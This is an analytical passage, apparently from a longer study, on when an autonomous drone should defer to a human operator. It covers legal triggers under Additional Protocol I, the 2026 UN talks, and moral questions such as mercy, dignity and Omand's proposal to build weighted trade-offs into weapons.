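Suppose the drone's first shot stops the truck, and two soldiers climb out. One waves a shirt and the other crawls towards a ditch. A camera can pick out the shirt and the crawling, but it is much less clear whether the first soldier is surrendering or signalling to friends, and whether the second is badly wounded or heading for cover with a rifle. The duty covers people who "should be recognised" as out of the fight, so an attacker cannot escape it by using a weapon that cannot detect them. A force creates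 this problem itself when it sends a drone that cannot detect surrender against people who may well surrender.

The trigger can therefore be crude. The drone should hold fire on anyone who shows one of a list of signs, such as raised hands, a white cloth or prolonged stillness, and refer the case to a person. Some of these people will still be fighting, and enemies may learn to fake the signs. Article 37 prohibits faking surrender in order to attack, but the prohibition will not protect troops from enemies who break it. How long the drone can wait for a decision depends on whether anyone is in danger in the meantime.

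Parachutes raise a narrower problem. Article 42 protects someone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress, at least during the descent, but not airborne troops. A radar that detected the aircraft catching fire could establish most of the facts the rule requires.

The ICRC also seeks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. That would remove many of these cases, but not the case of the two soldiers by the truck, because a weapon could still target vehicles, and their crews can surrender.

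### Medics, hospitals and dams

Article 12 protects medical units, Article 15 civilian medical staff and Article 21 medical vehicles. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 already protected army medics. A red cross or red crescent on a white background makes them easier to recognise, and software can be trained to detect it. But the emblem only signals the protection, so an ambulance is still protected when mud covers its markings.

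Correctly identifying a rifle and an enemy uniform does not settle whether the person is a lawful target. Suppose the drone finds three wounded soldiers beside the truck and a fourth kneeling over them with a rifle on his back. Software trained to treat an armed person in enemy uniform as a combatant will probably classify him as a target, even if he is a medic. The law allows medics to carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so the rifle alone does not remove a medic's protection. Article 22 of the First Geneva Convention covers army medical units, and Article 13(2)(a) of the protocol has a similar rule for civilian ones.

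Suppose the kneeling soldier fires his weapon. He keeps his protection if he is driving looters away from his patients, but loses it if he is helping his unit ambush an enemy patrol, because he has then left his medical role. The shot looks the same in both cases, so an observer has to work out whom he is shooting at and why from the previous few minutes and from what both sides are trying to do. A machine could assemble much of that evidence, and future systems may interpret it well, but the evidence may support either reading, and someone still has to decide whether he was defending patients or taking part in the battle. A sensible trigger would refer any possible medic, ambulance or group of patients to a person, even when the software had classified the target as a combatant with high confidence.

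Buildings are easier to find because they do not move. Article 53 protects major cultural and religious sites, Article 54 protects food supplies and waterworks that civilians need to survive, and Article 56 protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. NATO commanders already put such places on a no-strike list during planning, and the drone can compare its position with the list. The exceptions are harder to judge. A dam loses its protection under Article 56(2) only if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations, outside its normal function, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A map cannot show whether these conditions are met, so the drone should not attack any site on the list, and only a person should be able to remove a site from it.

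### Expected civilian harm

Proportionality appears twice in the protocol. Article 51(5)(b) classifies a disproportionate attack as indiscriminate, and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibits planners from launching one. The military advantage weighed against the harm must be "concrete and direct".

When the bus pulls up behind the truck, the drone's software might count thirty passengers, measure the distance between the vehicles and calculate that the blast would probably kill four people. These are estimates from facts, and a computer may make them better than an officer looking at a small screen. Whether four deaths are excessive depends on what the truck is carrying. They almost certainly are if it is carrying blankets, but may not be if it is carrying rockets that its crew are about to fire at a crowded town. If it is carrying fuel for an assault that the commander expects tomorrow, reasonable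 officers could disagree. Military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit, and much of the information about the advantage is in the commander's plan rather than in the camera's view.

Michael Schmitt suggested in 2013 that commanders could set in advance the most civilian harm they would accept for each type of target, and program the machine not to carry out attacks expected to exceed it. This turns the proportionality judgement into a limit that software can apply. It works best when targets of one type have roughly the same military value, but the value of a fuel truck changes between the day before an assault and a week after it. A low limit reduces the risk of an excessive attack but does not remove it, because even one civilian death is excessive if destroying the truck brings no military advantage.

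Sari adds a difficulty about timing. Nobody can compare harm with advantage without knowing what the target is, what it does and what surrounds it. When the drone chooses its own truck, nobody knows these things until it has chosen. The commander who switched it on cannot have completed the assessment, however conscientious they were. Sari identifies three ways to deal with this:

- send the drone's pictures to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack;
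- have the drone make the assessment, although lawyers almost universally doubt that current systems can make the necessary value judgements;
- program the drone to break off as soon as it detects a risk to civilians, which greatly limits its usefulness.

The last of these is harder than it sounds because the rule also protects civilian property. A road with no people near it will still have walls, wells and power lines. A planner might therefore require a person to decide whenever a civilian is visible, but allow some minor property damage within limits set beforehand. This distinction between people and property is a policy choice that the protocol itself does not make.

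Other precautions raise similar questions. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to choose methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Waiting for the bus to leave may be one such method, so a person who receives a referral needs to be able to tell the drone to wait, as well as to attack or return. Under Article 57(3), if several targets would give a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least, so a drone that ranks four trucks by ease of attack is using the wrong standard. Article 57(2)(c) requires advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Deciding whether they do also requires evaluation.

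### When circumstances change

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Of all the rules, this one comes closest to requiring referral to a person, because it applies after someone has already approved the attack.

A machine is well suited to comparing the current scene with the one the commander approved. It can detect that a second vehicle has arrived, that the truck has stopped outside a clinic, or that it lost the truck behind a hill for forty seconds. The Norwegian military manual, which Sari cites, requires troops who lose sight of a person before an attack to identify that person again. The drone can do the equivalent by treating whatever it detects after a gap in tracking as a new target.

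Suspending the attack rarely calls for an evaluation, and a drone that stops unnecessarily usually loses only time. Resuming it means deciding that the change does not matter legally, which can require every evaluation the earlier rules contain. So the drone can suspend the attack by itself but should need a person's authority to resume it. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and searches for enemy radars, already abandons its attack automatically if the target radar stops transmitting.

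If the drone's camera records the bus but the software ignores it and nobody sees the picture, a force could argue that the bus never "becomes apparent" to anyone. The better answer is probably that those responsible had to do everything feasible to verify the target, and displaying a picture they already had was feasible. Even so, a careful planner will make the arrival of any new vehicle a trigger rather than leave the point to a later argument.

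### Does the law itself require a human to judge?

These triggers would be good practice whichever view of the law is right. Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires them or allows a force to leave the person out altogether if its machines are good enough.

Human Rights Watch made an influential case for human judgement in its 2012 report. It argued that telling a fighter from a frightened civilian often depends on reading the person's intentions, and that proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would do, which programmers cannot specify in advance for every situation. This argument is largely about machines' competence, so it weakens as they improve.

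The ICRC bases its argument on the people the rules address, "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and not on how good the machines are. On its view, as Sari sets it out, these people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that determination to a machine process, though machines may carry out technical tasks that support it. Because an autonomous weapon acts without intervention after activation, the commander has to judge its possible strikes beforehand, for the whole area and period in which it will operate. The ICRC wants tight limits on area, duration and type of target because no one could make that judgement honestly without them.

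Richard Moyes, a campaigner on weapons issues, went further in a 2016 paper for the ICRC that Sari also cites. He argued that a human has to apply legal judgement to the attack on each specific military objective at the time, and that programming a machine to do so would be "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law". For the drone on the road, a person would have to decide about each truck.

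The opposing view is that the law regulates how well an attacker performs the required tasks, not who or what performs them. Schmitt took this position in a 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, arguing that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that their legality depends on whether people use them in compliance with the rules. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, similarly argued that how well a task is done matters more than whether a human or a machine does it. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* instead treats the rules on distinction and proportionality as obligations on persons, not weapons, so the weapon need not make legal determinations, but the people who use it must still comply. William Boothby, a retired British military lawyer, calls the article on precautions "agnostic" about whether a human takes them.

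Article 57 imposes a duty to take care, so it goes too far to summarise this, as people often do, as a claim that only the outcome must be lawful. The states that drafted the article rejected wording that would have required attackers to "ensure" they had identified their targets correctly, and instead required them to do everything feasible. An attacker who does so can kill civilians by mistake without breaking the duty, but carelessness breaks it even if the truck turns out to be full of soldiers. A force that wants to use a machine instead of a person therefore has to show that the machine's checks are careful enough. A good record of hits is evidence of that, but it does not excuse skipping a check that someone could easily have made.

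Sari divides verification into four tasks. An attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether that kind of object is legally a military objective, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one already assessed. Before a force launches a Harpy munition, people have decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and loaded a library of their signals. The munition then detects a signal, checks it against the library and confirms the individual radar. It performs most of the verification but has little room for interpretation, because the signal it detects is the feature that makes the radar a target.

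Sari contrasts this with a more ambitious system, modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, which uses deep learning to recognise targets. The hypothetical version searches an area for both mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and chooses among them. People still define the categories, but the system recognises members by learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. If it could also adjust those features or its own confidence threshold, it would begin to change people's legal classification. Altering the definition of a target would therefore be a good decision to reserve for a person, even if the system is allowed to apply that definition.

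Sari uses this division to argue against the ICRC's claim that legal assessments can never be delegated to a machine. The last task cannot happen until the drone has found a particular truck, so no commander can complete the verification when activating the drone. If the law forbade machines to perform any legal part of the verification, every autonomous weapon that selects its own targets would be unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, so Sari thinks the ICRC has to give up its claim.

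The objection is strong, but it depends on what counts as the attack. The ICRC treats the attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, so a commander can judge it in advance if the conditions are restricted enough. That judgement might be quite reliable in an empty stretch of sea where every vessel of a certain type is a warship, but it would not be on a road that farmers use. Under the ICRC's approach, the practical test is whether the commander can know enough beforehand, and the drone fails it unless someone narrows the mission or stays in contact.

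Sari also limits forces' discretion. If people can feasibly verify a target and would do so more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. The duty no longer requires this where the delay would destroy the military advantage and the machine can verify targets to the necessary standard. This conditional legal duty is very useful for writing triggers. If a drone can circle over a road for an hour with a working radio link, and its operator is better at judging whether a doubtful truck is a lawful target, the force has no good legal excuse for not asking the operator. It may have one when a ship has only seconds to stop a missile.

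The two sides disagree about whether a machine may confirm that a particular truck is military, but they are closer on the bus. With present technology, Sari and the ICRC would both require a person to decide whether the attack justifies killing the four passengers before the drone could fire. Sari might reconsider if the machines improve, but the ICRC would not.

### What the UN talks have settled

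States have argued over the same question for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts negotiated a "rolling text" of draft elements for a possible international instrument.

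The version of 5 June 2026 stated that human judgement and control were needed for compliance with international law, but did not require constant direct control. It also called for a responsible chain of command, including "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this phrase could mean that a human must carry out the assessment, or only that a human must answer for it while machines do some of the work. The first meaning might require the drone to refer the question about the truck to a human, while a commander's orders that morning might satisfy the second.

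When the experts met for their final session on 31 August, the chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns, according to its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The United Nations transcript shows that Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest continuing human control over a weapon in operation. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control, and that the critical thing is human judgement in applying the law. On this reading, a software limit that keeps the drone on its ten kilometres of road counts as control, provided a person has judged what effects to expect within that limit.

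Delegates also disagreed about when the judgement has to take effect. One proposal would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Bangladesh warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural" and wanted a decision based on the circumstances of the attack. Even the ICRC accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon. It asked for control of the weapon's effects in a specific attack, which a person could exercise through limits set beforehand, provided they are tight enough for someone to foresee the result.

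The experts adopted their non-binding report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Russia and the United States insisted on late changes that removed a reference to ethical considerations, as well as language on predictability and explainability. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that Washington had sought flexibility over the exercise of human judgement.

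According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on record before the experts adopted the report that it did not regard the references to control and human judgement as a new legal standard or as requiring constant direct control. The chair had earlier described the notion as a means of ensuring compliance, not as an obligation under existing law. The consensus therefore does not settle the dispute between the ICRC and its critics. States agreed that human judgement is needed, but still disagreed about whether a person must exercise it during an attack and whether existing law already requires this.

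The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reported that around 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The conference president told reporters that some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate", so the participants chose "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

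The resulting mandate, agreed on 21 November, gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

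Until 2028 at the earliest, no treaty will specify when an autonomous weapon must wait for a person's decision. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. For now states do decide this themselves, so a drone designer who wants to know whether to refer the bus to a person has to rely on the protocol's existing rules and on how their government's lawyers read them.

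## Identifying the moral and ethical questions that need a person

A drone attack could comply with every rule in Additional Protocol I and still kill people whom many soldiers would have spared. The law limits what an attacker may do, but it usually leaves the attacker free to hold back. A planner who wants a person to judge moral questions therefore needs triggers for referring lawful attacks to that person, and no treaty lists such triggers.

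### Lawful attacks that trouble soldiers

The best-known examples are five accounts that the American philosopher Michael Walzer collected in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), each by a soldier who had an enemy in his sights and did not want to shoot. In 1917 Wilfred Owen's unit held its fire on a lone German running towards it with his arms stretched out, because "he looked too funny". Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath 700 yards away, disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, and handed the rifle to a sergeant, who killed him. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell spared a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. At Anzio in the Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan told a soldier to scare off a German who was wandering about enjoying the sunrise. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, took aim at an Austrian officer, saw him light a cigarette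 and could not fire.

All five men were lawful targets, and Walzer does not think it would have been wrong to kill them. On his account, soldiers lose their right to life by fighting and do not regain it while they are washing. The soldiers who held fire were kind and did "less than is permitted". The cases therefore support the modest claim that a decent person may have reason to hold back from a killing that both law and morality allow.

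Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, offers a stronger case. He described it in a lecture reported in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* (2019). Near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border, his team noticed a girl of five or six circling their position with some goats, and realised that she was reporting it to the Taliban by radio. Scharre said the rules of war would have let them shoot her, but that doing so would have been wrong. According to Burt (2018), the team moved away and regrouped somewhere safer. Scharre believes that a robot programmed to follow those rules would have fired.

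Some lawyers would dispute his premise. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) states that force against a lawful target must not exceed what a legitimate military purpose requires. If the team could have left, shooting the girl might have failed that test. Yoram Dinstein, a legal scholar quoted in Renic's *Battlefield Mercy*, describes a much wider permission to attack ordinary combatants wherever they are, even off duty or in retreat. So a planner may not know whether the girl raises a legal question or a moral one. This uncertainty hardly affects the trigger, because the drone should stop and let a person decide in either case.

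Renic also compares two episodes from the 1991 Gulf War. On the Highway of Death, Western forces bombarded retreating Iraqi troops for ten hours, killing 400 fighters and losing nobody. Most observers accepted that the attack was legal, but many found it excessive. Elsewhere, British helicopter pilots circled over Iraqi tanks so that the crews could get out, then destroyed the tanks. A drone that stops a truck on the road might be able to give the people inside the same chance, but only if someone thinks of it. A person can come up with good answers to a moral question besides approving or refusing.

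Armies have sometimes turned such scruples into professional rules, which makes them ethical questions in the narrow sense. Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army in the American Civil War forbade soldiers to fire on outposts, sentinels and pickets except to drive them in. A machine that can recognise a sentry can apply a rule like that, so it would need a person mainly for the exceptions. But Walzer points out that arrangements confining killing to open battle have never been stable, because they favour the larger and better equipped army and the weaker side refuses to keep to them.

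### Dignity, responsibility and mercy

Opponents of autonomous killing often appeal to dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said in 2016 that people targeted by a machine become "zeros and ones" in its sights. The ICRC explains that the concern is with how people die, not only whether they die. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, adds that a weapon may attack people on too little evidence that they did anything to justify it. Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that autonomous killing dehumanises those who use the weapon as well as those it kills.

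The argument from dignity makes any attack on a person a trigger for human judgement. This is a reserved decision, so the drone does not have to recognise anything morally special about the scene. But artillery crews kill people they never see, and few people think a gunner has to consider each victim. If dignity requires a deliberate choice about every death, much of ordinary warfare violates it. Defenders of the argument can reply that the gunner at least chose where and when to strike, but that makes it an argument about responsibility rather than dignity.

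The ICRC explains the concern about responsibility by comparing two instructions. An operator who controls a weapon directly can specify a particular armoured vehicle, at a particular street corner, at that moment. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon specifies only a target description, an area and a period. That person can later explain what caused the attack, since the truck matched the description, but may be unable to give a reason for destroying that truck in those circumstances. On this argument, the trigger for human judgement is any target that no person has individually selected. This includes empty vehicles as well as people, so it would refer more decisions to the operator than the dignity trigger does.

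In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon in a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing, and Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. The platoon fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

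This was a mistake of fact, so it does not belong with Walzer's cases, and it is awkward evidence for trusting human judgement. Ramos concedes that software which flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome. The story better supports the narrower claim that after a bad killing, someone should be able to say they chose it. Ramos would accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

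Scharre has suggested that fewer soldiers would suffer *moral injury*, the lasting distress that can follow an act against one's own moral beliefs, if autonomous weapons did the killing. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) disagrees. Alexander, a US Navy officer, thinks operators may feel responsible for what a machine does, just as a commander feels responsible for what marines do out of sight. The argument draws on philosophy, not on a study of people who operate such weapons. If the argument is right, operators would still feel guilt when the machine makes the choice.

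The case for mercy rests on the freedom not to shoot. An autonomous weapon attacks when the target matches its programming, whereas a human in the same position "still has a choice", as the ICRC puts it. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, says that autonomous weapons cannot recognise "the value of hesitation". The trigger would be a lawful human target who seems to pose no present threat, such as someone asleep, washing or running away, or a small child. This would interrupt the operator less often than a rule covering every attack on a person, but it is much harder for a drone to apply, since no planner would have listed the cigarette that stopped Lussu from shooting.

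Mercy also requires orders that allow it. Renic notes that American military law permits the death penalty for a combatant who wilfully fails to do their utmost to destroy enemy troops. Suppose the drone finds the truck's crew asleep under a tree and refers the decision to its operator. If the operator has to give a military reason for refusing, they have little real choice. The orders would need to say that an operator may decline such an attack without giving such a reason.

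### The line between people and equipment

The dignity trigger depends on distinguishing people from equipment, as General Mike Murray did in 2021, when he headed the US Army's Futures Command. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reported his remarks to a conference on the law of future war. Murray described a swarm of a hundred or more drones flying in low and jamming American sensors. He doubted that a person could make a hundred separate decisions to fire, and asked whether anyone needed to when the targets carried no crew. But he wanted a human involved in the decision whenever the weapon would have "a lethal effect against another human".

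Murray thought this was well within current policy, but it is stricter than the directive, which has no general rule about human targets.

His wording matters because equipment often has people in it, as the truck on the road has a driver. If the trigger is an attack *aimed* at a person, the drone may destroy the truck without human approval, but if the trigger is a lethal effect on a person, it needs approval first. The ICRC observes that weapons designed to destroy objects can also kill people inside or near them. A system may also misidentify its target. According to Breaking Defense, Patriot air-defence batteries in automatic mode mistakenly killed three American and British pilots in 2003.

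A Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how little the narrow version protects people. According to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, operators sent a drone towards a petrol station and its software selected the object to hit, probably propane tanks. The drone missed and exploded nearby. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that it killed Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy as they ran for shelter. The software was targeting equipment, so a trigger for attacks aimed at people would not have stopped it. Murray's version might have, since people can be expected at a petrol station in a city. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime, in which case the operators should never have launched the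 drone.

Other forces have already crossed even the narrow line. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, probably the first people to die this way. AI identified the targets, and the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that "everything will be dead" in the chosen area. *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* (Savage Minds) reports that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" and renewed the ICRC's call for a ban, which Human Rights Watch also wants. A ban goes further than a trigger, which would allow the weapon as long as it waits for a person's decision.

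Murray's broad wording is the better trigger. A drone can apply it cautiously by treating every vehicle as crewed unless it has good evidence that nobody is inside. This is a severe restriction, because almost every truck on a road has a driver, so the drone would have to wait for approval of nearly every attack. It could still search and track by itself, and a defensive system could still shoot down missiles and uncrewed aircraft.

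### Limits as an extension of the user's will

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a person can have *meaningful human control* over a system without being present when it operates. Many states and campaigners use this phrase for the human role they want to require, though they dispute what it means. Wood starts from the claim that machines do not decide anything. They take inputs and produce outputs, so a commander who launches a drone is not handing it a decision.

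The commander can limit what the weapon might do. A drone with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, and one with a single grenade cannot bring down a large building. The commander also chooses the place, the hours, the sensors and the description of the target. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its user can keep it away from building sites, or send it out at night when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy machines. If the user understands the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, the weapon is an extension of the user's will. Someone who orders the destruction of every armoured vehicle in one map square has willed each of those attacks.

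In Wood's view, mistakes do not change this. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters controls the grenade, even if it also kills a civilian nobody knew was there. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. For Wood, meaningful control requires a human only in the policy loop. Wood adds that a rule requiring direct control of each attack would outlaw missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

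He then uses the argument to criticise systems that keep a person in the firing loop. Users of software that recommends targets can defer to it until they become, in his phrase, "meat-robots pressing buttons". He calls such systems *will-offloading*. Someone who spent a morning setting limits for the drone may have exercised more judgement than an operator who approves forty suggestions in an afternoon. This is a serious warning for anyone who writes triggers, since each referral requires a person to respond to a machine's output.

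Under Wood's conditions, the user must be competent and act in good faith, the limits on time and place should be narrow, and weapons that keep learning in the field are probably unacceptable. He adds that showing autonomous weapons can be controlled is not an argument for using them.

*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, disputes the premise, shared by Heller and Wood, that machines do not decide. It mainly argues that a machine that does not decide in the human sense can still change what human decision-makers do. No person selected the truck, whether or not the drone's selection of it counts as a decision.

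Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers whom Wood discusses, set a stricter standard. They say a system is under meaningful control only if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Wood answers that no law requires this of a weapon, and that people control plenty of devices that respond to no reasons at all. For example, a smart thermostat might cool his office because he is wearing a thick sweater, even though a colleague who is coming to visit will fall ill in the cold. Wood says he still controls the thermostat, and that the moral failure is his for not thinking of the colleague.

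That is a good defence of control, and setting limits beforehand can preserve responsibility for a killing. But it does not preserve the chance to think again, which is what matters for a moral trigger. The owner of the thermostat would have changed the setting on seeing the colleague arrive. Lussu had also made up his mind in advance, believing that the war was justified and that it was his duty to fire, and he changed it when he saw one man light a cigarette. If the five soldiers in Walzer's accounts had sent machines to carry out their earlier intentions, the four enemies who lived would probably have died, even though the machines would have been under perfect control.

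### Omand's proposal to build in moral weights

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, would build some of the moral reasoning into the weapon. In 2014 he chaired a commission which concluded that nobody could program an autonomous weapon for ground operations in a way consistent with the Geneva Conventions. In a June 2026 talk, adapted as Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, he said advances in AI had changed his mind.

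Omand starts from the questions a human in the loop must already answer about the target, the expected civilian harm and the alternatives. He calls these "weighted trade-offs". Commanders would assign the weights, and a trained system would use them to choose the best action. People would supervise the system and step in if circumstances changed, but the system would act by itself when there was no time for a human decision.

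Suppose a commander assigns 10 points to destroying a fuel truck and minus 4 to each expected civilian death. If four bus passengers are likely to die, the total is minus 6 and the drone holds fire. On the eve of an assault, the commander raises the truck's value to 20, so the total becomes plus 4 and the drone fires.

Omand's best argument is about accountability. An officer may never be able to reconstruct a choice made in three seconds under fire, but an investigator could read the weights in a log and ask the commander to defend them. The person who set the weights would answer for the result. Omand claims only that the machine could apply moral reasoning that people had done beforehand, not that it would be a moral agent. He also thinks European forces have little choice, because Russia and China are already fielding autonomous weapons and he sees no realistic prospect of a treaty banning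 them.

The philosopher Seumas Miller had already answered this kind of argument, without naming Omand, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025). He argues that software cannot respond to innocence, courage or mercy, because these are not physical properties. It can respond only to measurable stand-ins. His example is a rule to shoot only weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms who are not close to other bipeds. The stand-ins reflect the moral views of a few programmers and commanders, and a soldier on the spot might see at once that they did not fit the case. Miller would therefore prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop, but would accept some with a human on the loop under strict conditions.

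Miller's further claim that no reliable correlation between moral properties and measurable ones is likely to exist seems too strong. A program trained on thousands of soldiers' judgements might predict quite well when they would hesitate, even without understanding mercy. But it would be more useful for spotting moral questions than for answering them, because a mistaken referral to a person causes a short delay, whereas a mistaken decision to fire kills someone whom a soldier would have spared.

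Omand's moral factors also leave a gap because they come from the laws of war, such as necessity, proportionality and the protection of civilians. A sleeping crew with no civilians nearby would score as an easy target. A commander could add a weight for mercy, but would then have to assign a number to details such as a soldier's cigarette. *Handle With Care* (2023), a Harvard Kennedy School paper, objects to using the law as the moral standard at all. It argues that the good reasons for legally permitting combatants to harm morally innocent people do not extend to robots, and that the test should be individual human rights.

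### Writing a moral trigger when people disagree

Philosophers disagree even about whether it is wrong to kill a soldier who is taking a bath. In 2020 Daniel Restrepo argued that it is wrong, in most circumstances, to kill a soldier who is unaware of any danger and is doing nothing of military value. Zając replied in *Spare Not a Naked Soldier* that such a soldier is a recurrent threat, because washing and sleeping keep him fit to fight, just as cleaning keeps his gun fit to fire. On this view he remains a threat while he rests, as a driver stopped at a red light is still on a journey, and he may be helpless against a sniper but still a mortal danger to somebody else. Renic takes a middle position and thinks mercy is praiseworthy when the enemy poses no immediate physical threat, but unjust when the danger is imminent and significant.

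Others disagree about who may kill. Some revisionist philosophers of war hold that soldiers on the unjust side have no moral right to kill anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most revisionists also think that individuals should follow their conscience when it conflicts with the law.

A trigger can work despite much of this disagreement because it settles who decides and leaves the decision itself open. Zając and Restrepo would give opposite orders about the bather, but both could recognise him as the kind of soldier they disagree about. Planners can treat a serious dispute like this as a reason to ask a person. Choosing to ask is still not neutral. Zając could object that every pause gives the enemy time, and that soldiers whom an operator spares will go back to killing people. A pacifist would want a person to stop every attack. Someone in authority therefore has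 to decide which disputes are reason enough to ask a person.

It also matters who receives the question. Graves passed the decision to a sergeant, who fired. Lussu asked his corporal, who also refused to fire. A force that wants consistent answers can send all such cases to one officer, but that officer's blind spots will then consistently harm the same kinds of people.

A force could organise its moral triggers as a fixed list, requiring a person's approval, for example, for any attack on a child, on someone asleep or washing, or on troops in retreat. Engineers can test a drone against such a list, and every crew works to the same standard. But like any condition set in advance, the list will miss whatever its writers did not foresee. In *Empathy and Jus in bello*, Cutright makes the same criticism of "checklist" ethics among human soldiers. The broadest items depend least on foresight,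 which is another reason to prefer Murray's line to a list of sympathetic situations.

Letting the commander decide avoids some of these faults. A commander knows how much the truck matters that day and can tighten the conditions when the drone will pass near a camp full of exhausted conscripts. But the commander also has the most to gain from a quick attack, and may never see the people it kills. Two commanders on the same road could set different conditions. Discretion is safer if commanders may add to the fixed list but need approval from a higher authority to remove anything from it.

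The remaining option is to give any operator the right to stop an attack and refer it upwards. This covers unforeseen cases, because the operator only has to notice that something is wrong, not find it on a list. Finlay argues in *Justification and Legitimacy at War* that soldiers risk doing wrong if they have no moral guidance independent of their legal permissions, which is a reason to grant this right. But operators might stop attacks their comrades depend on. Trevelyan's sergeant complained that the German they let go would tell his friends where the British trenches were.

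A force can limit that risk by letting the operator pause an attack but not veto it, and by suspending that right when somebody is in immediate danger. On the road, the operator who sees the sleeping crew could hold the drone's fire and call the commander, who would have to look at the pictures and decide personally, and might still order the attack. This works only if an operator is watching, so a drone that flies out of contact has only the list and the commander's earlier instructions.

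## Choosing the stage at which the person decides

By the time the drone finds a truck, engineers have chosen the drone's camera, lawyers have reviewed the weapon, governments have approved the kinds of target and a commander has picked the road. A person could judge a legal or moral question at any of these stages. Someone who decides early has time to think and consult a lawyer but knows nothing about this particular truck, while an operator watching it on a screen knows far more but may have only seconds to decide.

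### Before the mission

The designers decide whether the drone can wait for a person to decide. They know what its sensors can detect, but not which road it will search or who will be on it. According to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, the most basic requirement is a design that lets users restrict how the weapon operates. If the software has no way to mark a clinic on its map, commanders cannot later order the drone to hold fire near one. Trials with real crews before the armed forces accept the weapon can show whether the planned human role works while the design can still be changed.

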